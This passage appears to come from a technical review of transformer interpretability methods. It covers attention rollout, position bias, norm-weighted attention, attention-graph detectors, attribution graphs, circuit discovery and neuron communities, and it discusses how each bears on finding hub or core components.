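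Combining layers is harder, because by the second layer each position already contains information from others. Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout traces it back to the original tokens by multiplying the layers' maps together:

$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1, \qquad A_\ell = (1-\lambda)\,I + \lambda W_\ell$$

Here W is a layer's attention map averaged over its heads, and I represents the residual stream, which carries each position's old content forward. Abnar and Zuidema set λ to 0.5 to weight attention and the residual stream equally. Their second method, attention flow, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the maximum flow from one node to another. A path with two edges weighted 0.5 and 0.2 counts as 0.1 under rollout and 0.2 under flow.

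"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested attention rollout and attention flow on a small six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. It measured how much each word mattered by blanking it out and recording the change in the prediction. The average rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. For a larger model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, the correlations with a gradient-based measure were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Neither model had a causal mask.

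With a causal mask, multiplying attention maps across layers strengthens the bias towards early tokens. This table extends the uniform attention example to several layers and shows the first token's share of the hundredth position's attention in the multiplied map.

| Layers | Attention only (λ = 1) | Equal shares (λ = 0.5) | Mostly residual stream (λ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
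| 3 | 14% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 59% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 98% | 57% | 1.2% |

Wu and colleagues prove the general result for attention without a residual stream. Under mild conditions, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows this but does not prevent it. Under a prefix mask, which makes the first K tokens visible to every position, the influence collects on those K tokens together, so the designer's choice of K would determine the size of the core.

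The results in the table also depend heavily on λ. After 12 layers, the hundredth position keeps 0.03% of its original content with equal shares, but 54% with λ at 0.05. The first token is also no longer a hub when λ is 0.05.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, 2026) estimated λ for each layer of ten language models by comparing the size of the attention output with that of the stream. If the stream has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, their formula gives a λ of about 0.05. They compared the predicted influence of each position on the last one with the influence measured from gradients. The error is the average distance that influence would have to move to correct the prediction, as a share of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of models and texts, the error was 0.62 with attention only,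 0.60 with equal shares and 0.09 with the estimated λ. Rollout in its usual form is therefore a poor basis for finding hubs in a language model.

Five of these models use ALiBi, which encodes position by subtracting a distance penalty from the attention scores. When Herasimchyk and colleagues removed everything except the mask and the penalty from these models' scores, the errors were still only 0.02 to 0.15. Most of the average influence profile can therefore be predicted without knowing what any head has learned to attend to, although the estimates of λ come from the trained models.

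In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) studies transformers before any training, using the same uniform map as the example above to derive the influence of each position after any number of layers. Influence is high at the start of the text, low in the middle, and high again at the very end, where the residual stream preserves the last token. In an untrained Qwen2-0.5B with 24 layers, the measured influence had a rank correlation of 0.99 with this prediction.

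The trained version had the same overall shape, but with sharp spikes. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, the spikes appeared at the joins, while the untrained model had none. Hubs like these should remain after correcting for a null model, because neither the mask nor the depth of the network can explain them.

Even without a mask, multiplying attention maps tends to make their rows alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, studied transformers that predict a person's age from blood measurements, with each measurement as a token. As the rollout went deeper, all tokens drew on increasingly similar mixtures of sources. Any token with a large share of that mixture looks like a broadcaster to the whole network. Biccari and colleagues warn that this convergence is not in itself evidence of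 learning, so they compare their trained models with randomly initialised ones.

### Weights and the vectors they multiply

An attention weight is only one of two factors that determine how much a head copies. The head's output at position i is

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the vector that the head's value and output matrices produce from the content of position j. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

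This changed the apparent hubs of BERT, an older language model without a causal mask. Its heads give very high attention weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the vectors they copy from it are short. Across all heads, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The separator was a hub by attention received but contributed little to the heads' output. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones.

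In current language models, the first token of a text seems to have much shorter value vectors than other tokens, despite the massive activations in its residual stream (*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, 2024). Suppose its vector is a tenth as long as the others in the example of a head that gives the first token 60% of its attention. Weighting attention by vector length then reduces the token's total from 62 to 6.2, close to the 5.19 it would receive under uniform attention.

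Norm-weighted graphs are therefore better for finding tokens that supply information, and they take little extra computation. Their rows no longer add up to 1, so an analyst has to decide whether to rescale them. Like the correlations between heads' output lengths, they ignore the direction of the vectors.

### Threshold sweeps as detectors

Researchers have mostly used attention graphs to classify texts, not to look for cores. In *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021) used them to tell human writing from machine writing. They counted the edges, cycles and connected components of each graph at several thresholds, added features from persistent homology, and gave the results to a simple classifier. The maps came from BERT, and each text had at most 128 tokens.

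The table gives the accuracy in per cent. Half of the texts were human, so guessing would score 50.

| Texts | Attention graphs | BERT trained for the task | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and GPT-2 Small | 87.7 | 88.7 | 68.1 |
| Amazon reviews and GPT-2 XL | 61.1 | 60.1 | 54.2 |
| News and GROVER | 63.6 | 62.9 | 56.9 |

These generators are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The most useful feature, which reached 82% on the web pages by itself, depends only on the total weight of the maximum spanning tree. A star, in which one token connects to all the others, has the same total as a chain, in which each token connects to the next, if the edges have equal weight. The feature can therefore separate human from machine text without showing whether either has a hub.

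A direct successor, *AEyeDE*, by Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), averages the maps over all heads and layers and uses an image-recognition network to find patterns in the result. It performs best when the detector is trained and tested on texts from the same generator. Most other recent work tries to detect hallucinations, which are answers that are false or unsupported by the source material. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random sound one, so guessing gives 0.5.

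*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev et al., 2025) turns each attention weight w into a distance of 1 − w and finds the shortest set of links that attaches every token of the answer to the prompt. This is equivalent to tracking the graph's separate parts across every possible threshold. Weakly attached answers are more likely to be hallucinated. With at most ten selected heads of Mistral-7B, the detection AUC ranged from 0.60 on news summaries to 0.96 on a reading test.

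The mask affects this score too. Under uniform attention, a 50-token answer would have an average distance of 0.975 after a 20-token prompt and 0.992 after a 100-token prompt. The difference is small, but it makes answers to longer prompts look less well supported, so comparisons across prompt lengths should correct for it.

Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) report AUCs of 0.735 to 0.853 for four models on two sets of questions in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*. Their main feature is the sum of the attention that two linked tokens give out. Since each row of the attention map adds up to 1, this sum can vary only if it excludes each token's attention to itself, and it then measures only self-attention. This would explain why adding self-attention as a separate feature improved the AUC by no more than 0.013. Jalilifard and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish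 a harmful bottleneck from a harmless attention sink.

Two other detectors use more of the graph. *HalluZig* (2026) follows how the graph's shape changes from layer to layer, and *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) trains a graph neural network on both attention and activations. All these results show that attention maps contain information about a text or an answer. A detector can use this information whether or not the graph has a core, and the same was true of the networks that predicted perplexity from correlations.

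### Do attention weights show influence?

A classifier needs only a statistical link between the attention weights and the label, but a claim about a connective core is justified only if the edges show influence. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights show influence.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reported that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. If a model gives the same answer whichever words it attends to, a graph of its attention does little to explain that answer.

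Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on what one means by an explanation. A decision can have more than one adequate explanation, so finding alternative weights does not show that the trained ones are meaningless. They also tested whether the learned weights were useful outside the original model. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they gave the weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately, and it performed much better than the same network trained without them. The artificial alternatives did poorly on this test. On some data sets, though, uniform weights worked about as well as learned ones, so attention could not have mattered much there.

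Both papers studied small recurrent networks that read a text word by word, apply a single attention step, and classify the text. The inference is harder for transformers, because every position has a residual stream that bypasses attention, and many heads can copy the same information. Removing one strong edge may change nothing if another head supplies the information that edge carried.

The dispute is unresolved. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side has definitive theoretical support. Newer work increasingly tests the question by intervention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) shifts 16–24% of the attention in models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2 and checks whether their behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Biccari and colleagues use rollout only to diagnose how attention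 spreads, not as a causal explanation. Herasimchyk and colleagues successfully predicted average influence by position, but this does not settle the dispute because they did not predict which word mattered in a particular text.

An edge in an attention map shows which token position a head read from. Whether that information affected the output depends on the vector the head copied and on what later layers did with it. A researcher who finds a hub token should therefore block attention to it and measure the effect on the output, or use a graph whose edges already estimate causal effects.

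### A position is not a component

Suppose a token passes all these tests. In a detective story, many later positions might draw on the detective's name, and blocking attention to it might ruin the model's predictions. The name would be a real hub of that graph, but a text about tax law might not contain it. Nodes can't be matched across texts by position either, because position 40 may hold a name in one text and a comma in another, and a text with 30 tokens has no position 40.

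Shanahan's core is a fixed set of brain regions through which different contents pass at different times. A hub token is closer to one of those contents than to the core. In a comparison of a transformer with a global workspace, the detective's name would be an item in the workspace, and the workspace would have to be the parts of the transformer that make the name available.

The first position is the only one that every text shares, but it cannot be a core of this kind. Under a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself in every layer, so it can send information to later tokens but cannot receive any from them. The last token can receive information from earlier tokens but cannot send any to them. As with the layers of a model, positions in the middle could relay information between the most pairs. The hubs by attention received are at the start of the text, where there is least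 to relay. Information also cannot flow in both directions between any two tokens, whereas all ten connections among the pigeon's hubs are two-way.

Attention does resemble the connective core in one respect. Each row of attention weights adds up to 1, so tokens compete for weight, and one can gain it only if others lose it. But Shanahan's coalitions compete for a single core, and the winner takes all of it. GPT-2 Small has a separate contest for every head and position, about 14,000 in a text of 100 tokens, and each can have a different winner.

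An attention map can support a claim about how information moves through a particular text. A claim about the model would require a pattern that recurs across many texts, such as a head that regularly picks out one informative token and passes its content to most later positions. Since the head is the part that recurs, one would have to show that it relays different content in different texts and that other parts of the model use that content.

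## Attribution graphs: estimated causal links on a single prompt

An attention map records where a head read from, but not what later layers did with the information. Attribution graphs are meant to fill this gap. Each edge estimates how much one active part of a model contributed to another on a single prompt, and a researcher can test the estimate by changing the first part and measuring the second. But some of the steps in building the graph produce convergence or wide output regardless of what the model is like.

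### A stand-in for the MLPs

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, begin by replacing MLP neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, with features that are easier to interpret. They train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but, unlike in an ordinary transcoder, can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

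$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k\to\ell}\,a^{k}$$

Here x is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a is the list of feature activations, and ŷ is the reconstruction of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training penalises reconstruction error and active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features. On average, 88 of them are active on a token, and the reconstruction error is about 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with 235 active on average and an error of 21.7%.

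Replacing the model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. That is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. It adds back the exact difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's approximation of it, and holds the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the construction guarantees this match, it is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

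The graph has four kinds of nodes: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate next tokens, and "error nodes", which stand for the differences that the researchers added back. A feature that is active at two token positions counts as two nodes. With attention fixed, the direct effect of a source feature s on a target t is a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The weight w is the sum over all direct routes from s to t, both along the residual stream and through attention heads. If s has an activation of 3 and the weight is 0.5, s adds 1.5 to the input of t. A feature's incoming edges sum to its total input. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the transcoder provides no way to trace their sources.

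### Influence summed over paths

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide each node's incoming edges by their total, so that they add up to 1. If A is now the table of these shares, with a row for each target, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

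$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

One can picture this as a random walk that starts at the output and steps backwards, choosing each incoming edge with a probability equal to its share. A node's influence on the output is the chance that the walk passes through it. For several candidate next tokens, the method averages their rows of B, weighted by the probability the model gives each token.

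The pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by its share multiplied by the influence of the node it enters, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

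For example, in a made-up graph with four nodes, token T has an edge of weight 4 to feature F. Feature G receives 3 from T and 3 from F. The output receives 1 from T, 2 from F and −2 from G, so their shares of its input by absolute weight are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

| Node | Direct share | Through other nodes | Influence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 50% |
| F | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 80% |
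| G | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 100% |

F and G have equally strong direct edges to the output, but F also supplies half of G's input, which adds 0.5 × 0.4 to F's influence. A cut at 80% keeps T and F and removes G. The 98% edge cut then keeps all three edges among T, F and the output.

G's effect on the output was negative, so F raised the output directly and lowered it through G. The influence score uses absolute values, so it adds the sizes of these two effects instead of letting them cancel. After pruning, F appears only to raise the output.

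### What the construction builds in

Pruning keeps nodes that affect one chosen output, so the graph's paths converge on that output however the model is organized. Suppose a feature directly affects 50 others, but only five of them matter for the predicted token. The pruned graph will show about five of its outgoing edges, making a feature with broad effects look specialized. Late features that combine evidence for the answer keep most of their inputs and look like hubs. Convergence on one output is therefore weak evidence that the model has a core, and showing that a feature has broad effects would require graphs for many different outputs.

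Features can have wide output partly because of how the transcoder is designed. In the 18-layer model, whose first layer has no MLP, a feature in the transcoder's first layer can write to 17 MLP outputs, while one in its last layer can write to only one. Cross-layer features also replace chains of similar features. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a graph built with ordinary per-layer transcoders had a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in layer 1. If seven features with 10 outgoing edges each merge into one, the merged feature can have up to 70 outgoing edges, even though the underlying model hasn't changed.

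Fixing the attention patterns hides any component that works by changing where heads attend. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, induction heads complete "Aunt" with "Sally" because "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier. The graph shows that the name came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the heads attended to it. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question shows that the model copied the letter B, but not how it picked the correct answer. This is a serious gap for a theory in which processes compete for access, because attention is one of the main ways a transformer selects what to pass on.

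The graph also leaves out inactive features, including any that another feature has fully suppressed. In Shanahan's account, the winning coalition shuts out its rivals, so the graph could omit those rivals. Researchers can add suppressed features by hand, but only if they already suspect which ones matter.

Error nodes limit the search further. In the random-walk picture, every walk ends at either a token or an error node, and the replacement score is the share that ends at a token. In one example from a patent text, the score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, so even in the better graph, 39% of the influence came from unexplained sources. In a prompt that used scrambled spelling to disguise a request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

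### Other thresholds, other dictionaries

The node threshold strongly affects the size of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues report these figures for one prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for.

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
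| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A node can have at most 54 neighbours in the default graph and 235 in the largest, so degrees from different cuts are not comparable. Other papers use different cuts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) first selects the 4,096 most influential features and then keeps 80% of the node influence and 95% of the edge influence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computes edges only for the top 7,500 features, before any pruning.

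Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, measures how far such choices matter. The method prunes one attribution graph with B different pairs of node and edge thresholds and gives each edge a stability score:

$$s(e) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}\left[e \in E^{(b)}\right]$$

An edge's score is the share of the pruned graphs that contain it. An edge in four of five pruned graphs scores 0.8, and the edges that score 1 form the "consensus" graph.

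If each cut is stricter than the last, every graph contains the next one, so a consensus that keeps only the edges common to all of them just reproduces the strictest graph. Parekh found this on all 50 prompts tested with Gemma-2-2B. A full grid of thresholds probably has the same problem, since it includes the strictest combination. To avoid this, Parekh crosses the thresholds, for example by pairing a strict node cut with a loose edge cut and the reverse. With nine such settings, the consensus matched a single graph on only eight of the 50 prompts.

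On average, any two of the nine graphs from the crossed settings shared only a third of their combined edges, so a node could easily be a hub in one graph but not in another.

The evidence is mixed on whether the stable edges are the right ones. In an intervention test on 20 prompts, the nodes of the consensus graph shifted the output by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random nodes. Oddly, nodes with the same influence scores as the consensus nodes shifted it by only 1.6. Parekh also reports that the consensus keeps about 81% of the graph's total edge weight with one fortieth of the edges found by any setting. A random fortieth of those edges should then hold only a few per cent of the weight, yet the consensus beat random edges on only 37 of the 50 prompts. These two results are hard to reconcile if the score is simply the share of weight, as the paper defines it.

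Stability here refers only to changes in threshold. Parekh used one dictionary (the set of features that a transcoder has learned) for each model and left combining several to future work. The choice of dictionary also matters. For the same model and analogy prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length of 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7, about 60% longer, with per-layer transcoders. Path length is one of the two measures that make up the small-world index.

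Even two dictionaries of the same kind can produce different graphs. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) studies dictionaries that keep a fixed number of the strongest features at each token. When two such dictionaries are trained from different random seeds, the part of one graph that is missing from the other lies on features just below the cutoff. For instance, if a dictionary keeps 32 features, the 33rd gets no node, even if it is almost as strong as the 32nd.

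Learned features are not always better than the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs from transcoder features and from neurons. With 10 to 100 units active, one public family of transcoders had a higher replacement score than the neurons, but another type did not.

The number of layers that researchers trace can also change a hub's degree. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports a "heavy-tailed" distribution of hubs in a model of gene activity. The 4,065 features traced had an average of 343 edges each, with a maximum of 2,138, while 30 selected features in an earlier run had an average of 1,737. The earlier run followed effects through 12 later layers instead of three. Per layer, the average was 145 edges in the earlier run and 114 in the newer one, so most of the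 difference comes from the number of layers traced.

### Circuits of heads and MLPs

An older line of work avoids learned features by using whole attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes. Its aim is to find a circuit, a small set of edges that is enough for one task. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) give each edge from component j to component i a mask z between 0 and 1. Component i then computes

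$$y_i = f_i\left(\sum_{j<i}\left[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\right]\right)$$

Here y is a component's output on the real prompt, and ỹ is its output on an altered prompt with a different answer, such as one with the names changed. A mask of 1 keeps the edge, while a mask of 0 replaces y with ỹ. This replacement removes the information specific to the prompt but still passes on a realistic signal, so it disrupts the model less than setting the edge to zero. Training adjusts the masks so that few edges remain and the predictions stay close to those of the full model. At the end of training, each mask becomes 0 or 1.

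A circuit's faithfulness is measured by the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's, which is 0 if the two agree exactly. GPT-2 was tested on completing a sentence with the right name, with about 96.6% of edges removed. Learned masks gave a divergence of 0.25, compared with 0.92 for removing edges one at a time and 3.47 for ranking them by a gradient-based estimate. Scoring edges separately seems to miss how their effects combine.

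*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case in the same task. Four heads that stop the name movers from choosing the repeated name are essential but score low individually. A strict cut on the gradient-based scores lost some of them, while a looser cut followed by learned masks kept all four. These graphs can include such heads because every head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. An edge can therefore represent one head's effect on another head's attention, unlike in an attribution graph with fixed attention.

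Coarse nodes also introduce bias, because a block has every edge required by any of its neurons. An MLP block of GPT-2 Small combines 3,072 neurons, so it could be a hub even if none of them is well connected. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) learned masks for blocks, heads and neurons at once, and found that many neurons inside supposedly important components were irrelevant to the task. Every MLP block was required for the name task, but most were unnecessary for a task about comparing years.

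More than one circuit can also be faithful on the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. They used rare tokens for some circuits and common ones for others, and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits had different edges but worked about equally well on each other's inputs. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared across most frequency groups were enough to recover at least 99% of a circuit's performance. As a control, the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, and their tests detected separate mechanisms in those models.

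So a head can have many edges in one faithful circuit and few in another, even though the model computes the same thing. Some studies use a test that can hide this difference, because it keeps every outgoing edge of each selected node, including edges that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Claims about degree depend on individual edges, so only the stricter test, which keeps only the selected edges, can support them.

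### Pooling graphs from many prompts

A connective core should be a property of the model, so its members should be hubs on many prompts with different content. Merging the graphs from these prompts tends to give higher degrees to features that appear more often. Suppose two features each have 10 edges whenever they appear, but one appears in 50 of 100 graphs and the other in two. If their partners are different each time, their degrees in the merged graph are 500 and 20. Dividing each degree by the number of graphs in which the feature appears gives 10 for both.

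Which partners a feature has matters as well as how many. A feature with the same 10 partners in all 50 graphs has a merged degree of only 10. It serves the same function repeatedly, whereas a core that carries different contents should have partners that vary across graphs.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) pools graphs from 100 prompts for each of several concepts, such as toxicity and sentiment. The graphs differed at the edges but shared certain features, which appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The study uses "core" for these recurring features, not for hubs that link modules. It had also selected the shared features because they predicted the concept well, and a random feature is a weak baseline if most features are rarely active. Features that are active equally often would be a fairer baseline.

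Dictionaries can also split a general role among many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. If a core's work were divided like this, none of its features would recur often enough to look like a hub. The researchers group similar features by hand to address this, but grouping can also create hubs, since a group of six features with five edges each can have up to 30 edges.

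Instead of merging graphs, one can start from the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. The trouble is interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs have a large weight although they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight V by a measure of joint activity:

$$V_{ij}^{*} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

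This removes many meaningless edges, but it also favours source features that are active often. If features i and j are active independently, the fraction reduces to the average activity of i. A feature active on 10% of tokens would then have edges 100 times as heavy as those of a feature active on 0.1%, if both have equal weights and are equally strong when active. The formula also leaves out everything that passes through attention.

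### Communities of neurons

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, pool over far more text by keeping only a short list of neurons for each prompt. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and scored every MLP neuron at the last token:

$$\left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h}\right|$$

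Here h is the neuron's activation and ŷ is the model's top prediction. The score estimates how much the neuron affects that prediction. The study kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 per prompt, and linked neurons that appeared together on more prompts than their individual frequencies would predict.

Each layer has 14,336 neurons, so the average neuron makes the list on about 3,500 of the ten million prompts. Two unrelated average neurons would appear together about 1.2 times by chance. The study requires an excess of eight standard deviations, which by a rough calculation means about ten joint appearances. The threshold is much higher for a very common neuron. The edges have no direction. They show that two neurons matter for the same predictions, not that one affects the other.

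A standard search for modules then divided the graph into communities, at six levels of detail. Shilov and colleagues tested those with at most 128 neurons on a further ten million prompts. For a chosen set of layers, a community passes if three conditions hold:

| Neurons set to zero in those layers | Required change in the prediction (KL divergence) |
|---|---|
| The community | At least 0.7 |
| All except the "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 |
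| All except the community and the "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 |

The first condition tests whether the community is necessary, the second whether the layers matter at all on that prompt, and the third whether the community is sufficient.

At least one community passed on 10.3% of the prompts. A single layer was enough to count, and all the other layers kept working normally, so a community that passed didn't necessarily explain the whole prediction. Requiring at least four layers lowers the figure to 8.7%, and requiring twelve lowers it to 3.3%.

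In one example, six neurons in six layers make the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing them changed the prediction by a median of 4.99. Keeping only these six neurons and four "always on" neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, changed it by 0.053. But removing any one of the six made almost no difference, because the others compensated. An intervention on one node can therefore miss a role that several nodes share.

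The "always on" neurons are the most interesting for a connective core. Shilov and colleagues use the term for neurons that appear on the list for more than 20% of prompts, and they removed 17 of them from the communities. They also left these neurons active in every test of sufficiency, so no community has been shown to be sufficient without them. These neurons could be a shared medium that many communities use, or a constant like the massive activations of LLaMA-2-7B. The same test with average values could check which.

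Like the functional modules in Qwen2.5, the communities cannot be used to identify connectors directly, because the search assigns each neuron to only one community at each level of detail.

### A null model that repeats the selection

Shilov and colleagues also built a good null model by exchanging neurons between communities within each layer, which preserves each community's size and layers and how often each neuron occurs. They then ran the same tests on the shuffled communities. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, the shuffled communities passed on 2.91% of prompts and the real ones on 9.94%. Nearly a third of the apparent success could therefore come from community sizes, layers and neuron frequencies alone.

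The same idea can be extended to attribution graphs, although token position now matters too. Take all the features that are active at one layer and one position of a prompt, and call this group a cell. The members of a cell can send edges to exactly the same targets. For each target, one can therefore shuffle its incoming shares among the members of the cell. If the cell C has k members, the expected share from feature s to target t becomes

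$$\mathbb{E}[A^{*}_{ts}] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r\in C}A_{tr}$$

Each target receives the same total input from each layer and position as before, which preserves the effects of the forward order and the fixed attention patterns. Tokens and error nodes stay where they are. Each feature is active on the same prompts as before, so its activation frequency does not change.

The analyst then recomputes the influence scores and repeats every cut, including any preselection such as the top 7,500 features. The shuffling has to start from the unpruned graph, because the nodes that survived the original pruning were selected using the real edges.

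For pooled graphs, one can calculate how often a feature should survive by chance. All members of a cell are equally likely to survive the cuts after shuffling. If m of the k members survive on average, each has a chance of q = m/k. Over all the prompts on which feature f is active (at one position each, for simplicity), the expected number of graphs that keep it, and the variance, are

$$\mathbb{E}[N_f] = \sum_p q_p, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(N_f) = \sum_p q_p(1-q_p)$$

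Suppose q is always 0.1. A feature active on 1,000 prompts should appear in about 100 graphs, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so 110 appearances would be unremarkable. A feature active on 100 prompts should appear in about 10, with a standard deviation of 3, so 40 appearances would be ten standard deviations too many. Ranking features by the number of graphs they appear in would wrongly put the more common feature first.

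Frequent survival shows that a feature matters, not that it is well connected. The shuffled graphs can also supply expected values for a feature's degree, the variety of its partners and the density of links among the top features. A feature with a very large activation will still stand out, because the shuffle spreads its heavy edges over the whole cell. A stricter version preserves strength by dividing each target's total among the members in proportion to their overall outgoing weight:

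$$A^{*}_{ts} = \frac{o_s}{\sum_{r\in C} o_r}\sum_{r\in C}A_{tr}$$

Here o is a feature's total outgoing weight in the original graph. Hubs whose members are linked more densely than this predicts would be harder to attribute to a few strong features.

### Testing the edges by intervention

The best argument for attribution graphs is that their edges, unlike a correlation between two coordinates, yield predictions that an experiment could disprove. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as separate paths would predict.

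In more systematic tests on 20 prompts, the researchers removed every feature in turn and measured the change in later features. These changes agreed fairly well with the influence scores, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

Part of this agreement is built in, however, because the tests hold the attention patterns fixed, as the graph does, and so nearly always confirm a direct edge. The tests are more informative about indirect effects, where one feature changes a second and the second changes a third. They cannot detect effects that work by changing attention.

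The predictions get less accurate over more layers. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the direction of the effects agreed fairly well, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. This matters for betweenness and path length, which assume that influence carries along whole chains of edges.

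Better predictions about features do not guarantee better predictions about behaviour, either. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* shows that recalculating which features will be active after an intervention makes predictions of feature activity much more accurate. But in one of its tests, the more accurate feature values gave less accurate predictions of the model's behaviour.

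To test for broadcasting, a researcher would have to change a candidate hub in the original model, let the attention patterns change in response, and measure the effects on features in many modules rather than on one predicted token. Features of similar strength from the same layer and position would serve as controls.
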